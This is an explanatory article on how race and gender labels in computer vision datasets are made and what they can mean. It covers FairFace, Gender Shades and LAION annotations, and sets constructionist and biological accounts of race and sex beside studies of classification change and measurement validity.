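# Race and gender labels in computer vision datasets: fixed categories or constructed, changing ones

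## How people in images come to carry race and gender labels

Computer vision is the part of computer science that extracts information from pictures, such as where a pedestrian is standing or whether two photographs show the same face. Most of this work depends on image datasets, which are collections of pictures with information about each one. Many contain people, and some of these record a race and a gender for every person shown. Each label is typically one word from a short list, and is usually somebody's guess from the picture.

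Researchers use race and gender labels to test whether a system works as well for Black women as for white men. The labels are contested because many scholars hold that societies create racial and gender categories, that these categories vary by place and period, and that nobody can reliably infer them from a face.

### Datasets, labels and ground truth

A label, or annotation, is a value attached to an image or to a person in it, such as "female" or "South Asian". Developers use labels both to train a program and to evaluate it. During training, they give the program many labeled images, and its internal settings gradually change until its output matches the labels as often as possible. During evaluation, they run the trained program on images that were not used in training and count the mismatches. Researchers call the labels ground truth because both stages treat them as the correct answers.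 If the label is "female" and the output is "male", the program's score goes down, even if the annotator misjudged the photograph.

In an extract from the 2023 book *Unmasking AI* on the Rubin Museum's website, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini argues that the people who draw up a list of labels and the people who apply it all judge from their own position in society, and that "Decision-making power is ultimately what defines ground truth." Buolamwini applies this argument to categories whose boundaries somebody had to choose, not to things like gravity. For example, a program trained only on the labels "male" and "female" cannot assign a third.

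How much race and gender labels matter to a system depends on its task. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, a survey of 92 face databases by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), distinguishes face recognition from face classification. Recognition matches a picture to a particular individual, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or police compare a suspect's photograph with a file of mugshots. For that, a dataset needs a name or number for each person, and race and gender labels are needed only if someone later checks whether errors are spread evenly across groups. Classification puts a face into a category such as a gender, a race or an age band, so the label is the program's output.

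### One photograph, from web page to record

Early face datasets consisted of studio photographs. For FERET, a collection funded by the US government, photographers took 14,126 images of 1,199 people in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996. This changed in 2007 with Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset of more than 13,000 pictures taken from the web. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a history of 133 face datasets, describes how many others quickly followed, scraping images (copying them automatically and in bulk) from Google, Flickr and YouTube, often without consent. Researchers who scrape a million faces generally can't ask the people pictured how they identify, as they could with volunteers in a studio.

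To build FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 faces, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) began with a public collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and kept only those with licences that allow reuse and alteration. The photographer normally picks the licence, so a woman whose friend posted a holiday snapshot of her could be included without having had a say in the licence. A detection program then drew a box round each face, and the researchers kept the face if the box measured at least 50 by 50 pixels.

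Kärkkäinen and Joo had already chosen the possible labels. They started from the US census categories, counted Latino as a race, and made Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian separate categories because, in their view, these groups "look clearly distinct". They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. The final list had seven races, two genders and a set of age groups.

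Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then looked at the woman's face and chose from the list. If at least two of them agreed, their answer became the ground truth. If all three differed, the picture went to three more workers, and if they could not agree either, it was discarded. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the remaining labels, ran it on the whole dataset, and rechecked by hand every label that differed from the model's output. In the finished dataset, the woman on the beach is a cropped face labeled with a race, a gender and an age range. Discarding the disputed pictures probably removed some of the people who fit the list worst, so the people in the dataset fit its categories more neatly than those in the original pictures.

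A race or gender label can come from one of four sources: the person pictured, a document or name, workers' judgements, or a model.

Some labels are self-reported, meaning they come from the person pictured. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) consider self-reporting especially important where official documents may conflict with how people identify, for example when someone's gender differs from the one ascribed to them at birth. But they also point out that existing datasets rarely include a way to contact the people in them.

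Labels taken from documents and names are convenient, but they depend on how the original clerk classified people. A well-known example from outside computer vision is the long dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The dispute is based on records from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, which classify people as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of the journalists who published the COMPAS analysis said he did not know how the county assigned these categories. Police forces may use what people say, state records or an officer's impression, and a person's recorded race can change from one record to the next within a single jurisdiction.

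Human annotators assign perceived labels, which are based on how a person looks to the annotator. The annotators may be crowdworkers, as for FairFace, or the researchers themselves.

Models also assign perceived labels, and they can label far more images than human annotators could. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people in a collection of 400 million captioned web images, the kind of data developers use to train image generators. A detector drew boxes around people, and about 200 million boxes remained after the team discarded the smallest. Three general-purpose image-and-text models labelled a sample of these for gender and for race or ethnicity. The team kept mainly the cases where all three agreed, trained a smaller classifier on them, and used it to label the rest. The classifier matched the test labels 97.2% of the time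 for gender and 87.4% for race or ethnicity, but those labels came from the same three models, so the figures mostly measure agreement between machines. Two people therefore checked 648 of the images. They found no case where the classifier confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

### Why developers compare groups

A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on a smaller group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a test with 100 items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong is still 90% accurate overall. Disaggregated evaluation addresses this problem by reporting performance separately for each group. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires drug companies to break down trial results by race, gender and age.

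The figures below are invented. They describe a program that has to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

| Group | People tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, group A | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Women, group A | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Men, group B | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Women, group B | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 41 | 4.1% |

The overall rate is 4.1%, but the rate for women in group B is 20%. Splitting by gender alone gives 2% for men and about 7% for women, and splitting by race alone gives about 2% for group A and 9% for group B. Neither split shows how high the rate is for women in group B, so Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting combinations of groups as well as single ones.

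Group fairness turns the comparison into a requirement: a measure such as the error rate should be equal, or nearly so, across groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo write one version of it as

P(Ŷ = Y | A = j) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = k) for all groups j and k,

where Ŷ is the program's output, Y the answer that counts as true, and A the person's group. In words, the chance of a correct output must not depend on the group. To express how far a program falls short, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the best group's accuracy and the worst group's. A perfectly even program scores 0. The invented one scores ln(0.99/0.80), or about 0.21.

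Group membership, A, is itself a label in the dataset, and an error in it counts a person's result under the wrong group. Gender classification results depend on the label even more, because the same label serves as both the correct answer and the person's group.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made such comparisons famous. In the spring of 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling to software developers. Roughly 80% of the people in one existing test set and 86% in the other had lighter skin, so they built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They picked Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because many women sit in those parliaments and because people's skin colours in the three African countries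 and the three Nordic ones are near opposite ends of the human range.

For gender, they used the same two labels as the companies' products and assigned them from each politician's name, title ("Mr" or "Ms") and photograph. The paper acknowledges that these labels record who is "perceived as" a woman or a man, and that a binary does not capture transgender identities. None of the companies had documented whether its product was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex.

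In "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru labeled faces by skin type rather than race, using a six-point scale from dermatology. They argued that racial categories vary between countries and over time, and that people who identify as Black in the United States have skin of many shades, so a test set could include many Black faces and still miss the darkest skin. Three annotators rated the faces first, and a dermatologist gave the definitive rating. The analysis then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", partly because a rating from a photograph can easily be off by one type.

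The error rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set and at least 61% of each classifier's errors. Worse photographs of the African politicians do not seem to explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were sharp and evenly lit and the politicians varied most in skin type. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one else. The cause need not be skin colour itself, however. They acknowledge that hairstyles, other conventions of gendered appearance or face shapes that were rare in the companies' training data could have produced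 the same pattern.

The three companies responded quickly, all releasing new versions by August 2018. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. However, *Saving Face* (2020) suggests that companies may reduce gaps only on the tasks that outsiders test. It reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the only task on which auditors had publicly tested both.

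IBM has since left the market for face analysis, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, an anniversary page from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. The League no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. In 2022 Microsoft stopped offering gender prediction to new customers of its face service and gave existing customers until June 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites the risk that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft kept the capability for some accessibility tools, including its app Seeing AI.

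General-purpose models can now label gender in pictures too. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) showed pictures of people to four such models, all since overtaken by newer releases, and asked for a binary gender. On one dataset, the models matched the label between 95% and 99% of the time, and their match rates for women and men differed by about one to five percentage points. On a second dataset, three models did about as well, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal matched the label 49% of the time. The gaps between women and men are mostly far smaller than those of 2017, though the pictures and the groups differ too much for a direct comparison.

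Any such comparison needs groups. In an image dataset, the groups come from labels that someone chose and assigned.

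## What it means to call race and gender constructed or fluid

People arguing about race and gender labels often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a category exists because of how people live and classify each other, or would exist anyway. The second is whether a person's membership in that category can change.

A category is socially constructed if social practices and history created or shaped it. A person's membership in a category is fluid if it can change over time, between settings or between observers, and fixed if it cannot. Critics of fixed categories often use "fixed" to mean both natural and unchanging, but constructed and natural categories can each have fixed or fluid membership.

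| | Membership is fixed | Membership is fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Being a baby boomer | Being married |
| Not constructed | Being a twin | Having a fever |

Constructed things can also be real. A banknote is printed paper that buys bread only because people accept it, but someone without money still goes hungry. Hanna and colleagues make the same point about race. They argue that historical events, political power and colonial conquest shaped racial categories and could have shaped them very differently, but that the categories still affect people's lives.

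Calling a category constructed also does not mean that people can choose whether they belong to it. In 1982 and 1983 Susie Guillory Phipps sued the Louisiana Bureau of Vital Records to change her recorded race from Black to white. She was descended from an 18th-century white planter and a Black slave, and a 1970 state law classified anyone with at least one thirty-second "Negro blood" as Black. Her lawyer called a retired professor, who cited research that most white people in Louisiana had at least one-twentieth such ancestry, enough to make them Black under the same law. Legislators had chosen the fraction and could have chosen another, but Phipps lost and could not change her recorded race. In *Racial Formation*, the sociologists Omi and Winant (1994) use the case to illustrate how hard it is to define race and how deeply the state is involved in defining it.

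### How societies make kinds of people

Omi and Winant call the process behind such cases racial formation. In 1994 they defined it as the process by which racial categories are "created, inhabited, transformed and destroyed" (quoted by Carbado and Harris in *New Racial Preferences*). According to the website Global Social Theory, the 2014 edition refers to racial "identities" instead of categories, so the later wording covers how people see themselves as well as how others classify them. Omi and Winant also describe racial projects, which combine an interpretation of what race means with an effort to distribute resources along racial lines. Hanna and colleagues argue that turning race into a variable in a dataset is a racial project.

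Racial categories have often appeared and disappeared in American history. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes how the 1870 and 1880 censuses included "mulatto" for people of mixed Black ancestry. The 1890 census added "quadroon" for people with one Black grandparent. Both were gone in 1900, "mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920, and from 1930 the census classified anyone with any African ancestry as Black under the "one drop rule".

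Judges were no more consistent about who counted as white, a status that for a long time decided which immigrants could become citizens. In 1922 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, born in Japan, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, born in Punjab, reasoning that he was Caucasian but not white. Benthall and Haynes conclude that racial statistics "do not reflect a stable 'ground truth'".

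The philosopher Ian Hacking adds that classifying people can change them. In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, he calls classified people "moving targets". Experts define a kind of person, the definition changes how people see themselves and behave, and the experts then have to revise it. Hacking calls this the looping effect. His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. The first patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists were encouraging patients to produce more.

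Hacking claims that in 1955 multiple personality "was not a way to be a person", but by 1985 it was. By then, people could understand themselves and live as multiples, and meet others who did the same. He prefers this to the stronger claim that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, which invites an argument about whether the condition is real. The more modest claim also fits conditions that existed before they were named. Hacking thinks it absurd to say that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950, but true that nobody then lived as one.

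People can also take over a classification. Hacking's example is gay pride, through which gay people regained control of a category that doctors had defined. But the looping effect only works if the people classified, or those who deal with them, know about the classification. A woman whose holiday snapshot ended up in FairFace probably doesn't know which of its seven race labels she was given. If the label affects her, it will do so through systems and institutions that use the data.

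### Race and gender as social positions

Hacking describes how categories of people arise. The philosopher Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, asks what race and gender categories should mean, and defines both by how a society treats people with certain bodies. A person is a woman, on this definition, if three things are true:

1. Other people regularly observe or imagine that she has bodily features which they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
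2. In her society's dominant ideology, those features mark her as someone who ought to occupy positions that are in fact subordinate.
3. Being marked in this way plays a role in keeping her subordinate in some respect.

The definition of a man replaces "female" with "male" and "subordinate" with "privileged". The definition of a racialized group has the same structure, except that people take the bodily features as evidence of ancestry in some part of the world, and the group's position can be subordinate or privileged. For Haslanger, whether a person or group fits these definitions can vary with context. A woman may not always function socially as a woman, and Italians, Germans and the Irish were once racialized groups in the United States but no longer are.

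The first condition is about what observers see or imagine, which is also what an annotator records. A perceived label captures only this condition, since nobody can tell from a cropped face whether the person's society gives her less pay or less protection because of how observers perceive her.

Haslanger is looking for concepts that would help to explain and fight injustice, rather than reporting what ordinary speakers mean. Under the resulting definition, females who are not oppressed do not count as women. Haslanger accepts the startling consequence that feminism should bring about a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females. In *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016), the philosopher Katharine Jenkins objected that the definition leaves out trans women whom others do not see as female, and proposed a second concept of gender, based on identity, with equal standing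 to the first.

In *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, Butler (1988) describes gender as an identity that comes about through "a stylized repetition of acts", meaning ordinary gestures, movements and ways of carrying the body. Butler argues that these acts create the impression of a lasting inner gender rather than express one that already exists, and that without them "there would be no gender at all".

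In Butler's account, gender is constructed and could change, because people can repeat its acts differently, but most people may have little freedom to change it. Butler describes a performance under duress, in which society regularly punishes those who "fail to do their gender right" and history limits which styles are available. People therefore cannot pick a gender as they might pick a costume, and those who repeat the acts differently may face serious consequences.

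### The biological case for races

The philosopher Spencer (2014) argues in *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* that everyday racial categories have a biological basis, at least in the United States, contrary to what many philosophers and biologists hold.

Americans mostly agree on who belongs to which race but not on what makes someone a member. In a study of 449 American adults that Spencer cites, 54% accepted ancestry as relevant to whether a person is Black or white, 48% visible traits and 49% social relations. Spencer infers that "race" has no shared definition and names a particular set of groups. Americans take that set from the census, and the Census Bureau must use the one set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets federal standards for statistics. When Spencer wrote, OMB recognised five races: American Indian, Asian, Black, Pacific Islander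 and White.

In genetic studies, researchers take DNA from people around the world and use a program to divide them into a chosen number of clusters, K, so that people are as similar as possible within clusters and as different as possible between them. With K = 5, several studies have found roughly the same clusters: sub-Saharan Africans, East Asians, Native Americans, Oceanians, and a "Caucasian" cluster that covers Europe, North Africa and much of western and southern Asia.

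Spencer then compares the two lists using the Jaccard coefficient, the number of ethnic groups that two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. A score of 1 means the sets are identical. Black, American Indian and Pacific Islander each score 1.0 against the matching cluster. Asian scores 0.69 and White 0.57, because OMB counts South Asians as Asian while their DNA puts them in the Caucasian cluster. Spencer concludes that "race", as Americans use it, refers to something biologically real.

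This is a much weaker claim than older theories of race made. Only 4.3% of human genetic variation lies between the five clusters. Another 2.5% lies between populations in the same cluster, and the remaining 93.2% is among individuals within a population.

*Against a Radical Solution to the Race Problem* denies Spencer's claims that a word with inconsistent definitions must mean just the things it refers to, that "race" in American English names this set of five, and that the five-way partition is biologically real in the sense his argument needs. The choice of five is a weakness. In the 2002 study by Noah Rosenberg and colleagues that supplies Spencer's variation figures, the sixth cluster consisted largely of the Kalash, a small population in Pakistan. The program can find structure at several levels, and calling only one of them "race" requires a reason other than the DNA.

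Spencer (2019) later gave up part of the claim. *A More Radical Solution to the Race Problem* still identifies OMB's races with the five populations but accepts that Americans also use "race" in other senses. Political pollsters, for example, treat Hispanic as a race, though it matches no biological population. In *The Perils of Polysemy*, Jackson welcomes this change but argues that Spencer still merges genomic, legal and everyday uses of the word.

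Spencer's later paper also treats membership as a matter of degree. African Americans average 0.81 membership in the African population, and Mexican Americans average 0.48 in the Native American one. So even if Spencer is right, the biology doesn't support one-word labels guessed from photographs. A man whose grandparents all came from Delhi is Asian under OMB's categories and Caucasian by genetic cluster, while FairFace has a separate Indian category.

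### Sex as a binary that cannot change

The biological case about gender is different, because its supporters usually set gender aside and argue that sex is what matters. Humans have only two kinds of sex cell, eggs and sperm. On this view, a person's sex is determined by which kind the body is organised to produce, even if it produces none. They argue that sex is fixed because no treatment turns one type of body into the other, and that societies didn't construct it, just as they didn't construct the sexes of horses. Supporters add that sex, not identity, makes the difference in medicine, sport and prisons. The philosopher Alex Byrne went further in the 2020 paper *Are Women Adult Human Females?*, answering yes and rejecting the idea that being a woman is a social position.

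Haslanger could accept most of the biology, since the 2000 paper allows for a separate category of sex based on physical features. The disagreement is then about which category the word "woman" should name. Butler's challenge is more fundamental, because it holds that people know bodies only through expectations about gender, so nobody can observe sex apart from those expectations.

Others point to people whose chromosomes, sex organs and hormones do not all line up. Their number depends on the definition. The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling popularised an estimate of 1.7% of births, while the physician Leonard Sax counted only ambiguous genitals and mismatches between chromosomes and anatomy, and got about 0.018%. On either estimate, the great majority of people fit the binary. Defenders of the binary reply that these are variations in how the two sexes develop, not additional sexes.

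Governments and courts have recently adopted versions of this view. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which made it federal policy to recognise two sexes that "are not changeable". The order defines a female as a person who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and it requires passports to show sex according to its definitions. In November 2025 the US Supreme Court let the government apply the passport rule while a lawsuit against it continued. The order binds federal agencies, not the states, and a later president could revoke it.

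In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. The judges were interpreting one statute, which Parliament could amend, and said it was not their role to define "woman" for any other purpose. Trans people can still obtain a gender recognition certificate, which changes their legal sex for some purposes, including marriage. A trans woman who has one is a woman in marriage law and a man under the Equality Act, because legislators and judges decided that different facts about her count for different purposes.

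### How often people's classification changes

The largest study of whether individuals' recorded race changes is *America's Churning Races*, published in 2017 by Carolyn Liebler and colleagues. It linked the answers of 162 million people across the 2000 and 2010 US censuses. About 9.8 million of them, or 6.1%, had a different race or Hispanic origin recorded in 2010.

The rate of change varied widely by group. Among people recorded as non-Hispanic in 2000, 3% of white people, 6% of Black people and 9% of Asian people had changed category by 2010. Changes were much more common among American Indians, Pacific Islanders, people who had reported several races, and Hispanics. Many of these changes don't show up in the totals because large numbers of people left a category while others joined it.

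A person's answer to the census race question can change even when their identity has not. One member of a household often fills in the form for everyone, and a father may describe his daughter differently from how she would describe herself. Some people also find that none of the options fits, and they can easily choose a different one ten years later. In the 2020 census, according to KFF's *Revisions to Federal Standards for Collecting and Reporting Data*, 44% of those who said they were Hispanic either gave no race or were counted under "some other race".

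The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner studied classification by others, which is closer to what annotators do. In *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (2012), they used a survey that had followed more than 12,000 young Americans since 1979. At the end of most interviews up to 1998, the interviewer recorded whether the respondent was Black, white or other. The recorded race changed at least once for about 20% of respondents. Interviewers were more likely to record respondents as Black, and less likely to record them as white, after the respondents had been in prison, lost a job or fallen into poverty, even when Saperstein and Penner accounted for earlier classifications.

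The 20% figure probably overstates how often people's perceived race changed. If interviewers recorded the wrong race at random 1% of the time, about 14% of people would have at least one error over 15 interviews. But random errors would not be linked to prison or unemployment, so the link with social position is stronger evidence that perceived race changes.

Critics have disputed that link as well. In 2016 Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon attributed much of the pattern to measurement error. Richard Alba and colleagues argued that the changes were concentrated among people of Hispanic or mixed ancestry, whom the three options fit badly. Saperstein and Penner replied with *Still Searching for a True Race?*, whose title points to the main disagreement. Calling an interviewer's answer an error assumes that there is a correct one, but on a constructionist view, how others see a person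 is part of what race is. Both sides can agree that most people's classification was stable and that the instability fell mainly on those near a boundary.

There is less evidence on gender identity, and it comes from narrower groups. For *Gender Identity 5 Years After Social Transition* (2022), Kristina Olson and colleagues followed 317 transgender children in the United States and Canada who had already socially transitioned, for instance by changing their name, pronouns and clothes. After an average of about five years, 94% were living as transgender boys or girls, 3.5% identified as nonbinary and 2.5% identified as the gender that matched their sex at birth. About 7% had changed again at least once in that time. The children were volunteers, mostly with supportive parents, so the figures may not apply to other children.

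A Dutch study found more change, but it measured a wish to be of the opposite sex, not an identity. In 2024 Pien Rawee and colleagues analysed how 2,772 people responded to a statement about having this wish, first at about age 11 and then repeatedly until about 26. The share who agreed at least to some extent fell from 11% at the start to 4% at the end. Over the whole period 78% showed no such wish, 19% had one that faded and 2% had one that grew. Many of the 11-year-olds who agreed may always have thought of themselves as the girl or boy that others took them for. The two studies don't contradict each other, because most children who have such a wish never transition.

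### How official categories change

A category can also change while every person in it stays the same. For example, the Office of Management and Budget issued the US government's standard for race and ethnicity, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, in 1977 so that federal agencies could compare their data and enforce civil rights laws, and has since revised it twice.

| Year | Categories | Main changes |
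|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Four races, with Hispanic origin recorded separately | First common standard |
| 1997 | Five races, with Hispanic origin still separate | Pacific Islanders separated from Asians; people may report more than one race |
| 2024 | Seven categories of equal standing in a single question | Hispanic or Latino joins the list; Middle Eastern or North African separated from White |

AAPOR's *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards* (2025), a guide from an association of pollsters, describes the latest changes as the result of decades of debate. People of Middle Eastern and North African origin had long asked for their own category. This is an example of classified people changing the classification, as in Hacking's account of gay pride. The Federal Register notice (2024) also requires agencies to collect more detail than the seven categories unless they get an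 exemption.

A man whose parents came from Lebanon was White under the old U.S. standard for race and ethnicity and is Middle Eastern or North African under the new one, although nothing about him has changed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation* gives March 2029 as the deadline for adopting the new list, so until then different agencies may classify him differently.

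In September 2026 Wang, in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, reported on a Trump administration proposal to drop the census question about race. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that health officials would have less information, and Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* argues that Native American rights and funding would suffer. Whether governments and researchers should keep such categories is a separate ethical dispute. But removing the question would not remove race as Haslanger defines it, since employers, neighbours and police officers would still see and treat people differently.

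### Two hard cases

Haslanger notes that Brazil and the United States draw the boundary of "Black" differently. The Brazilian census offers five categories: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (of East Asian origin) and *indígena* (Indigenous). A woman from Salvador, in north-eastern Brazil, with brown skin, loose curls, and African, Portuguese and Indigenous ancestors might choose *parda*. If she then moved to Atlanta, many people would see her as Black, and some as Latina once they heard her accent.

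Her ancestry and skin are the same in both cities, while each country's list of racial categories is constructed. Whether her race has changed is harder to decide. If Americans treat her as Black and Brazilians did not, her social position has changed, and so has her race on Haslanger's definition, which treats race as social position. One could instead say that *preta* and "Black" are just different categories, like a size 44 in Italy and an 8 in the United States, but clothing sizes do not affect how the police treat her. Even within Brazil, the answer depends on the classification used, because the country's 2010 racial equality law counts people who call themselves *preta* or *parda* together as *negra*, or Black. A label such as "Black" is therefore incomplete without the classification system it belongs to.

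Suppose a dataset contains two photographs of the same trans woman, one from before her transition and one from after. In the first, she has short hair and a beard. In the second, after some years of hormone treatment, she has long hair and a softer face. Annotators label the first "male" and the second "female".

Her gender presentation has changed, but this does not show that her gender is fluid, because her gender identity may have stayed the same. Some trans people say that they were always women or men, while others describe a real change. Under the American executive order, her sex is male in both pictures. On Haslanger's definition, she may have functioned as a man in the first and as a woman in the second, depending on how people treated her. For Butler, the important difference would be in the acts she repeats every day, and a photograph shows only one moment of them.

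If the labels record how she looked to the annotators, both are correct. If they record her identity and she has always been a woman, the first is wrong. If they record sex as the order defines it, the second is wrong. A researcher who finds only a column headed "gender" cannot tell which label, if either, needs correcting.

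## What a label can stand for: identity, appearance, ancestry or skin colour

A "race" label can be as ambiguous as a "gender" label. "Black" may record what a woman calls herself, the box she ticked on a form, an annotator's impression of her photograph, the darkness of her skin or where her great-grandparents came from. These all give the same label for many people but not for everyone, so a researcher who confuses them can draw a false conclusion even when every label is correct.

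### Race and gender as several variables

In *The multiple dimensions of race*, the sociologist Roth (2016) separates six things that people call race: racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and ancestry. Roth argues that researchers often compare these as if they were a single variable, and that the choice between them can change how much racial inequality a study finds.

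Suppose a person named Robin grew up in Trinidad and now lives in Los Angeles. None of the values below would be unusual.

| Dimension | How a researcher could find out | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Ask an open question | Indo-Caribbean |
| Self-classification | Offer a form with fixed options | Asian |
| Observed race, from appearance | Ask someone who has seen only a photograph | Latino |
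| Observed race, after interaction | Ask someone who has talked to Robin | Black |
| Reflected race | Ask Robin, "What race do most people think you are?" | Middle Eastern |
| Phenotype | Measure or rate skin, hair and facial features | Medium-brown skin, wavy black hair |
| Ancestry | Trace the family or test DNA | Mostly northern India, partly West Africa |

American forms have no Indo-Caribbean category and count people of Indian descent as Asian, so Robin ticks "Asian". A stranger who sees Robin's photograph guesses Latino, and a new colleague who hears Robin's Trinidadian accent guesses Black. Several people have started conversations with Robin in Arabic, so Robin expects to be seen as Middle Eastern. This expectation is Robin's reflected race. It can differ from observed race, the race others assign, because people don't always know how others see them.

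Most of the methods in the table come from Hanna and colleagues, who reproduce Roth's scheme for fairness researchers. They leave out ancestry because geneticists and sociologists have objected to calling it race. They also describe how the US census moved from observed race to self-classification. Until 1950 an interviewer decided each person's race, and from 1960 people could state their own. A chart of the American population by race that spans those years therefore mixes the two, even where the category names stay the same.

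The word "female" is just as ambiguous.

| What the label records | Robin |
|---|---|
| Sex | Female |
| Gender identity | Nonbinary |
| Gender presentation | Masculine, with short hair and a suit |
| Pronouns | They |
| Legal marker | X on a Californian driving licence, F on a US passport |

A legal gender marker belongs to a document, so one person can have different markers on different documents. Pronouns are a poor guide to identity, since some nonbinary people use "she" or "he" and some people use different pronouns at work and at home. An annotator who had to choose between "male" and "female" would probably choose "male" based on Robin's hair and suit, which doesn't match Robin's sex, identity or the marker on either document.

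Hanna and colleagues point out that Buolamwini and Gebru's Gender Shades audit replaced race with skin type, a visible trait, but did not take a similar approach to gender. An equivalent gender label would have described each politician's presentation, such as whether they had long hair or a beard.

### Reliable labels that measure the wrong thing

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, which they call constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with the data used to measure it, and recommends social scientists' methods to them.

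One of their examples is a set of programs that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The programs are meant to find the people with the greatest needs, but they predict future costs instead. Even accurate cost records don't measure need alone, because costs depend both on how ill people are and on whether they can get treatment. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with similar needs, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such program were Black.

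Jacobs and Wallach assess a measurement by its construct reliability, which is whether similar inputs produce similar results, and its construct validity, which is whether the results capture the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

Height makes the difference easy to see. If *h* is a person's true height, Jacobs and Wallach write the *n*th measurement as

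ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error. With a good ruler the errors scatter around zero, so the average of many measurements comes ever closer to *h*. But suppose the heights come from dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate there, and men do so more often and by more. This adds a systematic error, *b*, which is larger for men:

ĥₙ = h + b + εₙ.

The average now approaches *h* + *b*. More measurements will remove the random part but not *b*, so men will still come out too tall relative to women.

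If three annotators choose between two labels and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, their majority vote will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. This calculation fails if they make the same mistake for the same reason. Three annotators who all take Robin's short hair as a sign of a man will choose the same wrong label, and more annotators would probably do the same.

Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test-retest reliability, which is whether a measurement stays the same when it is repeated later and the construct hasn't changed. They leave out agreement between raters because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. Such agreement matters a great deal for image labels, because the annotators are the measuring instrument, but it shows only whether the labels are reliable.

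*Shades of Race* (Feliciano, 2016) shows that observers can largely agree on a person's race and still differ from how that person identifies. The study used 4,676 profiles from the dating site Match.com, in which people had stated their own race, and at least seven students judged each person's race from the photographs alone. On average, 97% of observers chose Black for a person who identified only as Black. The corresponding figures were 92% for white people and about 80% for Latinos. For people who identified as both Black and Latino, an average of 77% of observers chose Black alone, although the form had an "other" option that explicitly covered multiracial people.

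Whether those observers were wrong depends on what the label is meant to stand for. Their answers are good evidence of how strangers see these daters but poor evidence of how the daters see themselves. A dataset that recorded the majority answer as "race" would look highly reliable but hide the difference between the two.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Applied to race labels from photographs, they suggest the following checks.

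| Aspect | A check on the labels |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Look through the pictures for implausible labels |
| Content validity | Decide which meaning of race the labels should capture, and whether the list of categories has room for it |
| Convergent validity | Compare the labels with a trusted measure of the same thing, such as people's own answers if the construct is identity |
| Discriminant validity | Find out whether the labels also follow something else, such as lighting or clothes |
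| Predictive validity | See whether the labels predict related facts that the annotators didn't have |
| Hypothesis validity | See whether the labels support well-established findings about race |
| Consequential validity | Ask what happens to people when others use the labels |

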